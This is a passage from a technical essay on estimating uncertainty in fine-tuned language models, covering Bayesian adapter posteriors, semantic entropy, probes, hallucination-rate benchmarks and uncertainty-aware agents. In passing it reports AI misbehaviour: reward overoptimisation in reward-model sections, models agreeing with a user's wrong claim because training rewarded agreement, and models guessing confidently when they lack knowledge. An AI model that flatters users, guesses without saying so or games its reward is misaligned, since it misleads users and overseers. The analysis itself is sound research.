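Here $b_j$ is a column of $B$ and $a_j$ a row of $A$. Training with the variational objective fits the probability that each switch is on and adds only 520 parameters. This resembles Monte Carlo dropout, except that the dropout rates are learned instead of set by hand. Switching off a fixed number of the matrices at random worked less well, and the best number to switch off depended on the questions.

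The gains shrink as the base model grows. On the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, BLoB reduced the average calibration error from 10.1 to 3.7. On the 32-billion-weight version, plain LoRA already had an error of only 5.1. BLoB reduced it to 4.0, an ensemble of three adapters to 4.1 and ScalaBL to 4.4. The ensemble was the most accurate of the four methods.

### Average calibration and individual errors

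The main results for BLoB, IVON-LoRA, ScalaBL and the training-free method are accuracy, calibration error and likelihood, averaged over a test set. A warning has to identify which answers are wrong, and better calibration does not necessarily help with that, as results with temperature scaling on ImageNet showed.

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared temperature scaling with the adapter posteriors on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights. On a set of science questions used in earlier papers, a plain adapter with temperature scaling was competitive with both BLoB and the training-free method. They conclude that someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier would probably do better to collect some labelled examples and apply temperature scaling.

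Shi and colleagues also applied the training-free method to BLoB's means, replacing the standard deviations that BLoB had learned with a single noise level. On four of the six question sets, the average calibration error was 3.9 with the single noise level and 3.8 with the learned standard deviations. BLoB's good calibration apparently doesn't depend on learning which adapter weights the data determine, which is the information that disagreement among sampled networks is supposed to reflect.

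*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) extends adapter posteriors to models with up to 30 billion weights. It reports its largest calibration gains under distribution shift and finds that corrections made after training still work well for small shifts. In the 2026 benchmark, Samplawski and colleagues tested a harsher shift by asking questions about medical images with heavy noise added. Wrong answers from Bayesian adapters had much higher entropy than wrong answers from plain adapters. But temperature scaling was again competitive, and a model that was uncertain about all its answers, including the right ones, would also do well on this measure.

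In a test of active learning, the model had to match a plotted curve to its formula. The Bayesian methods chose new training examples by mutual information, a measure of disagreement, and the others chose by entropy. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a better likelihood than the plain adapters. Some of that advantage may come from averaging the final predictions, which improves the likelihood whichever examples a method chose.

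Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing whether this uncertainty works as a warning. They sampled several adapters for models based on Llama 3.1, used them to generate free-form answers to trivia questions, and took the share of answers that matched as the confidence. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.821 for DALorRA, 0.819 for BLoB, 0.807 for the training-free method and 0.784 for C-LoRA, whose noise depends on the input. DALorRA and BLoB are too close to rank, given how much the results varied between runs.

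A warning with an AUROC of 0.82 would be useful, but the comparison doesn't include a plain adapter. One can also sample several answers to the same question from an ordinary model and measure how often they match. Without that baseline, the result doesn't show how much of the 0.82 comes from uncertainty about the weights.

### The frozen base

An adapter posterior describes the uncertainty about the adapter's weights that remains after fine-tuning. It treats every pretrained weight as certain, although most of a language model's knowledge, and probably most of its false information, comes from pretraining.

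The two-weight model shows the problem. Suppose pretraining has set $w_1$ to 3 when the right value is 1. Fine-tuning freezes $w_1$ and learns a posterior for $w_2$ from examples in which $x_1$ is always zero. At the input (1, 0), every sample from the posterior predicts 3, so the samples agree completely despite an error of 2. More fine-tuning data of the same kind would change neither the error nor the agreement.

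A real adapter is less cleanly separated from the base model because it alters layers that every question passes through. Sampling different adapter weights can therefore also change answers unrelated to the fine-tuning data. An answer might vary between samples if the base model stores the relevant fact weakly, but stay the same if it stores the fact firmly. This variation could still be a useful warning, but it would measure how easily noise disturbs an answer, and an answer could be stable yet wrong if the pretraining text repeated a falsehood thousands of times.

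The standard question sets are poorly suited to detecting this failure. In the 2026 benchmark, a pretrained Qwen3 model answered 91.2% of the harder school science questions correctly before fine-tuning and 91.8% after it, so nearly all its remaining errors probably come from the base model. Samplawski and colleagues note that accuracy on such sets depends mainly on the base model's existing knowledge, and that calibrating an adapter on them is a compute-intensive correction for familiar data. They recommend adapter posteriors chiefly where the base model has little relevant knowledge and the fine-tuning set is small. On a common-sense task with training sets of several sizes, the Bayesian methods had better calibration and likelihood on the small sets, but the results of all methods converged as the sets grew.

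The best argument for adapter posteriors is that fine-tuning causes much of the overconfidence. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that large models are well calibrated after pretraining but lose that calibration during fine-tuning, because a huge model can quickly overfit a few thousand examples. If so, the base model's probabilities already reflect much of its uncertainty, and the adapter posterior only has to keep fine-tuning from making them overconfident.

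The benchmark's figures support part of this defence. On a small set of two-choice questions, plain fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51% to 76% but worsened the negative log-likelihood from 1.66 to 2.61, so the model became much more confident in its remaining errors. However, a model that always answered 50–50 would have a negative log-likelihood of 0.69, so the base model was already badly overconfident on these questions. An adapter posterior that preserved the base model's uncertainty would therefore preserve a bad estimate.

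*Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty without an adapter by measuring the curvature of the loss around a finished model's existing weights, using approximations like those in Laplace-LoRA. This approach avoids limiting the posterior to what fine-tuning changed, but it brings back the problem of approximating the curvature of a very large network.

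### Reward models that report their uncertainty

The frozen base matters less when fine-tuning teaches the model what it has to judge. A reward model is a language model that developers fine-tune to score responses by how much people would prefer them. They then use the scores to train a chatbot or to choose the best of $n$ responses (best-of-$n$ sampling).

Both uses favour responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose 100 responses are equally good and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring response will be overrated by about 2.5 on average, and by more as $n$ grows. The result is reward overoptimisation, in which scores keep rising after the responses have stopped improving. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* gives an example from a chatbot trained for too long against a reward model. Its response had degenerated into repeated words and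 phrases, but the reward model scored it 7.1, while a second reward model, used as the standard, scored it $-0.9$.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) trained reward models with LoRA and fitted a Laplace approximation to the adapter weights. This gave each score an uncertainty that was meant to grow for responses unlike the training data. A selection rule can subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from each score. If one response scores 7 with a standard deviation of 3 and another scores 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, subtracting one standard deviation leaves 4 and 4.5, so the rule selects the second response.

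Yang and colleagues found that the uncertainty estimates reduced overoptimisation in best-of-$n$ sampling. This tests usefulness more directly than average calibration does, because the estimates had to improve the choice between particular responses. Later work, such as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), also applies Bayesian methods to the problem.

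Training a chatbot against such a score would be a harder test than choosing among a fixed set of responses. Training would favor responses that the reward model overrates with little uncertainty. The sampled adapters all give these responses similarly high scores, so the penalty would do little to discourage them.

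## Flagging wrong answers from deployed language models

A reward model's uncertainty can help a developer choose among responses, but a chatbot's user needs to know whether the one answer on the screen is wrong, and the chatbot often gives no sign. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reported in late October how often leading models guess when they don't know a fact. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

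### What the guessing rate measures

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the test. Each model answers 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics without any tools, and another language model grades every answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate, which it calls the hallucination rate, as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

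The formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean half of a model's answers are wrong. The table converts the rates into approximate counts for 1,000 questions. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 follow from its guessing rate and its net score of 48 (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones).

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or not attempted | Errors as a share of correct and incorrect answers |
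|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 | 21% |

Claude gives the most correct answers and also makes the most errors, because it attempts far more of the questions it can't answer. A warning would therefore be more useful on Claude than on Argon. The threshold from the earlier example, which catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct answers, would raise 205 flags on Claude, 140 of them on wrong answers. The error rate among Claude's unflagged answers would fall to about 6%, close to Argon's error rate, and they would include about 100 more correct answers than Argon gives. On Argon, only about a quarter of the flags would be on wrong answers.

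That threshold assumed a score with an AUROC of about 0.93, but the best adapter posteriors reached only 0.82 on trivia questions. If the scores for right and wrong answers again follow bell curves of equal width, a score with an AUROC of 0.82 would catch only about half of Claude's errors for the same share of false alarms, and 13% of the unflagged answers would still be wrong.

Models have been learning to guess less without any such add-on. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of the test and found rates of 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4, though both answered 39% of the questions correctly. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but had a rate of 26%, so knowing facts and knowing when to decline are partly separate abilities. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.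 The current version of the test has different questions, so its rates are not directly comparable with these. On that version, OpenAI's rate went back up, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The test probably overstates how often these models are wrong in everyday use, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and because a deployed model can often search the web.

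### Why free text is harder than classification

Most of the tests of disagreement so far gave the network a fixed list of answers, but a chatbot can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose four sampled networks are asked when a bridge opened and answer "1932", "In 1932", "It opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1932". All four give the same year, but if each network always uses its own wording, the mutual information between the text and the choice of network is 2 bits, the most that four networks can produce.

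A low probability for a whole answer may also just mean that the answer is long. If a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 99%, the whole answer has a probability of only 13%. Averaging over tokens can instead hide uncertainty about a single important token. If the entropy is zero on 199 tokens and 2 bits on the one that gives the year, the average is only 0.01 bits per token.

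In principle, one can add up disagreement over a text exactly. The mutual information between the weights $w$ and a text of $T$ tokens is

$$I(y_{1:T}; w) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(y_t; w \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before token $t$. Each term has to take account of what the earlier tokens reveal about the weights. If one network always writes 1932 and another always writes 1933, the year contributes 1 bit. After that, the text itself shows which network is writing, so later tokens contribute nothing. A program that went on giving the two networks equal weight could count the same dispute again each time the text returned to the date. Even the exact sum would still treat a difference in wording as seriously as a difference in fact.

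### Agents that can ask or look things up

A user tells a travel assistant to book a flight to Portland. More training data of the same kind wouldn't reveal whether the user means Oregon or Maine, so the uncertainty is aleatoric by the usual definition, even though the assistant could remove it by asking the user.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too limited for chatbots and agents. They find that popular definitions of the two contradict each other and lose their meaning once a model can interact with a user. They propose three research directions instead: uncertainty about tasks the user has not fully specified, follow-up questions that reduce that uncertainty, and ways for a model to express uncertainty in words rather than as one or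 two numbers.

Their criticism fits a result from Qchohi and Rossi's small transformer, in which extra examples in the prompt lowered the supposedly irreducible part of the uncertainty. But weight disagreement can still help an agent choose between asking the user, searching and handing the task to a person, since each suits a different cause of uncertainty. The agent would have reason to search if the disagreement were about a fact, and to ask if the request had two readings. A score that combined these causes would help less with that choice, even if it found as many errors.

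False alarms are also a much bigger problem in long tasks. If an agent takes 50 steps and a warning system flags 10% of correct steps, a flawless run would trigger five false alarms on average. To keep half of all flawless runs free of alarms, the system could flag only about 1.4% of correct steps, assuming that the alarms are independent. At that rate, a score with an AUROC of 0.93 would catch about 45% of wrong steps, down from 80% at the 10% rate. Missed errors matter more too, since *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) warns that an error in one turn can grow over later turns and become harder for people to notice.

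*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) observes that most research still centres on questions with a single reply. It lists four obstacles for agents: choosing an estimator, handling uncertainty about different kinds of things, modelling how uncertainty changes during an interaction, and a lack of fine-grained benchmarks.

### Scores that need no weight posterior

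Semantic entropy handles differences in wording by comparing the meanings of answers. Farquhar, whose earlier work defended mean-field networks, presented it with colleagues in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) as a way to detect made-up answers. The method uses one ordinary network.

1. Ask the model the same question several times, say ten, with random sampling switched on.
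2. Use a language model to check whether each answer implies another and the other implies it back. If both hold, put the two answers in the same group.
3. Estimate the probability of each group, either by adding up the probabilities of its answers or simply by counting them.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

If six of ten answers give 1932, three give 1933 and one gives 1930, the semantic entropy is 1.3 bits. Entropy over the exact texts is 3.3 bits if all ten wordings differ, even if they all give the same year. In the 2024 tests, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with about 0.7 each for entropy calculated without regard to meaning, a classifier trained on the model's hidden state, and the model's own judgement of its answer.

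Comparing ten answers can require up to 90 checks for implication, so later work has looked for ways to reduce the computation. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, describe a version that turns each answer into a list of numbers and groups lists that are close together. This is faster but may put "profits rose" and "profits did not rise" in the same group. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) keeps the original definition and develops an estimator that makes better use of each sampled answer. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses a different entropy formula and evaluates small and compressed models, using the 2024 versions as baselines.

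Checking long answers still takes a lot of computation. Pesaranghader and Li recommend breaking a summary into single facts and sampling fresh answers about each one. With ten samples per fact, a summary with 20 facts requires 200 extra answers. They also warn that the result depends on how random the sampling is, since too much randomness inflates the entropy and too little can hide real inconsistencies.

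A probe takes far less computation. It is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations while the model works on an answer. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer, a simple probe estimates the probability of an error as

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v^{\top} h + b)}},$$

and a developer fits $v$ and $b$ to answers that people have already marked right or wrong. It needs no extra answers and can give its estimate before the model has finished writing. Pesaranghader and Li cite research in which attention patterns in particular layers, measured while the model was still processing the question, strongly indicated whether it would go on to fabricate information. Unlike entropy, a probe learns from actual errors, so it might recognise a subject on which the model is consistently wrong. But it depends on the marked examples, and it may fail on questions unlike them.

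An even simpler method, stated confidence, is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, for example on a scale from 0 to 1. Pesaranghader and Li report that models often do better than chance at predicting whether their answers are correct. But the model generates this number the same way it generates other text, so training that rewards sounding confident can change the number without changing how accurate the answers are.

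Anyone who can send questions to a model can measure its semantic entropy or ask it to state its confidence. Probes and weight sampling require access to the model's internals, so only the developer of a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra could use them.

Pesaranghader and Li point out that entropy fails when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, and they propose using calibration error for these cases. But calibration error is an average over a test set, so it can't identify which individual answers are wrong. They also say that dropout, ensembles and Bayesian networks give estimates that are ready to use without calibration, which is hard to reconcile with Laplace-LoRA's 33-point calibration error on one set of science questions.

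### What sampling the weights could add

One can combine semantic entropy with a weight posterior by sampling several networks, collecting answers from each and grouping all the answers by meaning. The entropy of the pooled answers is then the average entropy within each network plus a term for disagreement between networks. Weight sampling has an advantage only when the networks disagree. If one always says 1932 and another always says 1933, repeated answers from either network alone have a semantic entropy of zero, while the pooled answers have 1 bit. The value of weight sampling therefore depends on how often deployed models make errors of this kind, which can't be determined from theory. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* says that an accurate model of epistemic uncertainty would almost certainly improve detection, but leaves that extension to later work.

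A fair test would use the same amount of computation for both approaches. It might compare 20 answers from one network with one answer from each of 20 sampled networks, on the same questions, to see which set better separates right answers from wrong ones. The adapter results on trivia questions did not include repeated answers from a single network.

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) includes two Laplace posteriors over adapter weights among its baselines. For each question, it samples 20 adapters and computes their total entropy and mutual information, but takes the answer from the ordinary adapter. A badly chosen prior can easily spoil this comparison. In an earlier version of the work, the prior was so wide that the noise was 25 to 45 times as large as the weights. The sampled adapters then spread their probability almost evenly over the possible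 first tokens, so the scores were weak evidence about the posterior method itself.

The researchers fixed this by matching the width of the prior to the typical size of the trained weights. They couldn't determine the width from the data, because they estimated the curvature from 200 examples and most directions in the adapter had no curvature. Those directions keep whatever spread the prior gives them, like the weight of the pixel that is always black. A weight posterior's score may therefore reflect a bad or lucky choice of prior, so studies that compare the methods need to report how they chose it.

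### Which errors could disagreement reveal?

A wrong answer can have several causes, and weight sampling suits some of them much better than others.

Wrong answers caused by gaps in knowledge are the most promising ones to flag with weight uncertainty. If the training text mentioned a minor composer once, many settings of the weights could fit that text equally well and still give different birthplaces, as in the two-weight example. Most questions in Artificial Analysis' test are of this type, so it would be a favourable place to try the method. Networks with these different weights can still agree on a wrong answer, though. If the composer was Norwegian, they may all answer Oslo, because that is the most likely birthplace for a Norwegian. The posterior would also have to cover the pretrained weights, which an adapter posterior does not.

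Disagreement between sampled networks does not, however, flag falsehoods that the model learned consistently. If thousands of pages repeat the same mistake, every well-fitting network will repeat it too, like the four networks that all gave the wrong class a probability of 99%. If a tenth of the pages had the correct version, the sampled networks might all give that version a probability of 10%, which would raise the entropy of their predictions a little but not their disagreement.

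Weight uncertainty also misses errors about facts that have changed since training. Pesaranghader and Li imagine a model that gives the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25% when the current figure is 5%. All the sampled networks would have learned the old rate, so sampling more of them would not expose the error. Looking up the current rate would expose it immediately.

Training by reward adds errors that have little to do with missing knowledge. Suppose a user asks, "I think the bridge opened in 1933, is that right?" and the date is wrong. If training has rewarded agreement with users, the sampled networks will probably all say yes, even though they might say 1932, or disagree with each other, without the hint. Varying the question may therefore reveal more than varying the weights, and Pesaranghader and Li recommend checking whether a model gives the same answer to differently worded versions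 of one question.

The same holds when training rewards a model for answers that please a grader. If every weight setting that earns a high reward produces such answers, the settings will agree. They might disagree in situations that were rare in training, where the reward didn't determine the model's behaviour, but a developer can't assume the errors will occur there.

A model may guess both because it lacks knowledge and because its reward favors guessing. Suppose it has a 20% chance of being right. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and declining earns nothing. If the test also deducts a point for a wrong answer, guessing loses 0.6 points on average. Jackson and colleagues warn about evaluations of the first type, which reward guessing. Networks trained on such a reward will guess whatever their weights, so they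 won't disagree about whether to answer. But they may give different guesses, and that disagreement would reveal their missing knowledge.

Sampled networks should disagree little on ambiguous questions. If a user asks when "the war" ended, every network may pick the same war, or every network may split its answers between two wars in the same proportions. In the second case, semantic entropy is high but disagreement is zero. If different networks happened to prefer different wars, disagreement would rise and suggest a lack of knowledge, even though the remedy is to ask which war the user means.

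Even a perfect posterior over the weights would leave whole classes of error unflagged. These include some of the most damaging errors, such as widely repeated falsehoods, which also sound plausible to readers. Nobody can estimate what share of errors would go unflagged without sorting a large sample of real mistakes by cause.

### Language models with random hidden units

Some small language models already use internal uncertainty to decide what to do next, although their weights are fixed. Ruffenach (2026), in *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling*, replaced some of the ordinary hidden units in a transformer with random ones. Each random unit computes a mean and a standard deviation from its input $x$ and from a short memory of its own recent state, then draws a value:

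$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\epsilon.$$

(The formula leaves out the memory.) Training penalises this distribution's divergence from a prior that the unit also learns. In a variational posterior over weights, by contrast, the formula is $w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, with the same $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for every input.

Sampling a network's weights means something different from sampling its hidden values. One draw of the weights can be used for many inputs, while a draw of the hidden values applies only to the current input. Training sets $\sigma(x)$ to whatever values lower the loss, so nothing makes it shrink as evidence accumulates or grow on unfamiliar inputs. Ruffenach reports mutual information across repeated passes, but this quantity measures how much the hidden noise changes the prediction, not how much the training data leave undetermined.

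The random units improved prediction at this small scale. In one matched comparison on 2,000 examples of story writing, the model with random units had a perplexity of 198 and a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 255 and 0.060 for an ordinary model. Ruffenach also found something close to the overpruning that Trippe and Turner described. Of two larger runs, the one with slightly better perplexity (112 against 114) had almost no activity left in its second and third random layers, since training had removed most of the randomness from the deeper part of the network.

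Ruffenach (2026), in *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models*, then built a controller on a model of this type. The model predicts the next token of a story from a window of 24 tokens. The controller runs it several times and combines the total entropy $H$, the mutual information $I$ and the rate $F$ at which the top token changes between passes:

$$U = 0.4\min\!\left(\tfrac{H}{3.5},1\right) + 0.4\min\!\left(\tfrac{I}{0.5},1\right) + 0.2\min\!\left(\tfrac{F}{0.35},1\right).$$

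The score increases by 0.1 if the model's confidence is below 20%, up to a maximum of 1. The model answers directly if the score is below 0.61, makes more random passes if it is between 0.61 and 0.75, gets extra context and tries again if it is between 0.75 and 0.89, and declines to answer if it is above 0.89. For example, $H = 2.8$, $I = 0.2$ and $F = 0.35$ give a score of 0.68, so the model makes more passes.

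In a test with 200 examples, the controller answered 180 and got 32 of those (17.8%) right. Ruffenach defines its utility as overall accuracy minus 0.02 times the average penalty for its actions, which gives 0.16 − 0.055 = 0.105. Ruffenach treats this positive figure as evidence that the controller works, but a utility above zero isn't enough to show that, because the same model might have scored higher by answering everything directly. A direct answer carries a penalty of 1 unit, compared with an average of 2.76 for the controller, so at the model's validation accuracy of 16.6%, its utility would have been 0.146. The 200 examples may have been harder than the validation set, so this doesn't prove that the controller made things worse.

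Ruffenach also reports that the controller avoided about 10% of the errors that answering directly would have produced. That figure counts answers that changed from wrong to right but leaves out any that changed from right to wrong. The test also accepts only one next word for a story, although many would be acceptable, so much of the uncertainty that the controller acts on comes from the writer's freedom to choose rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge.
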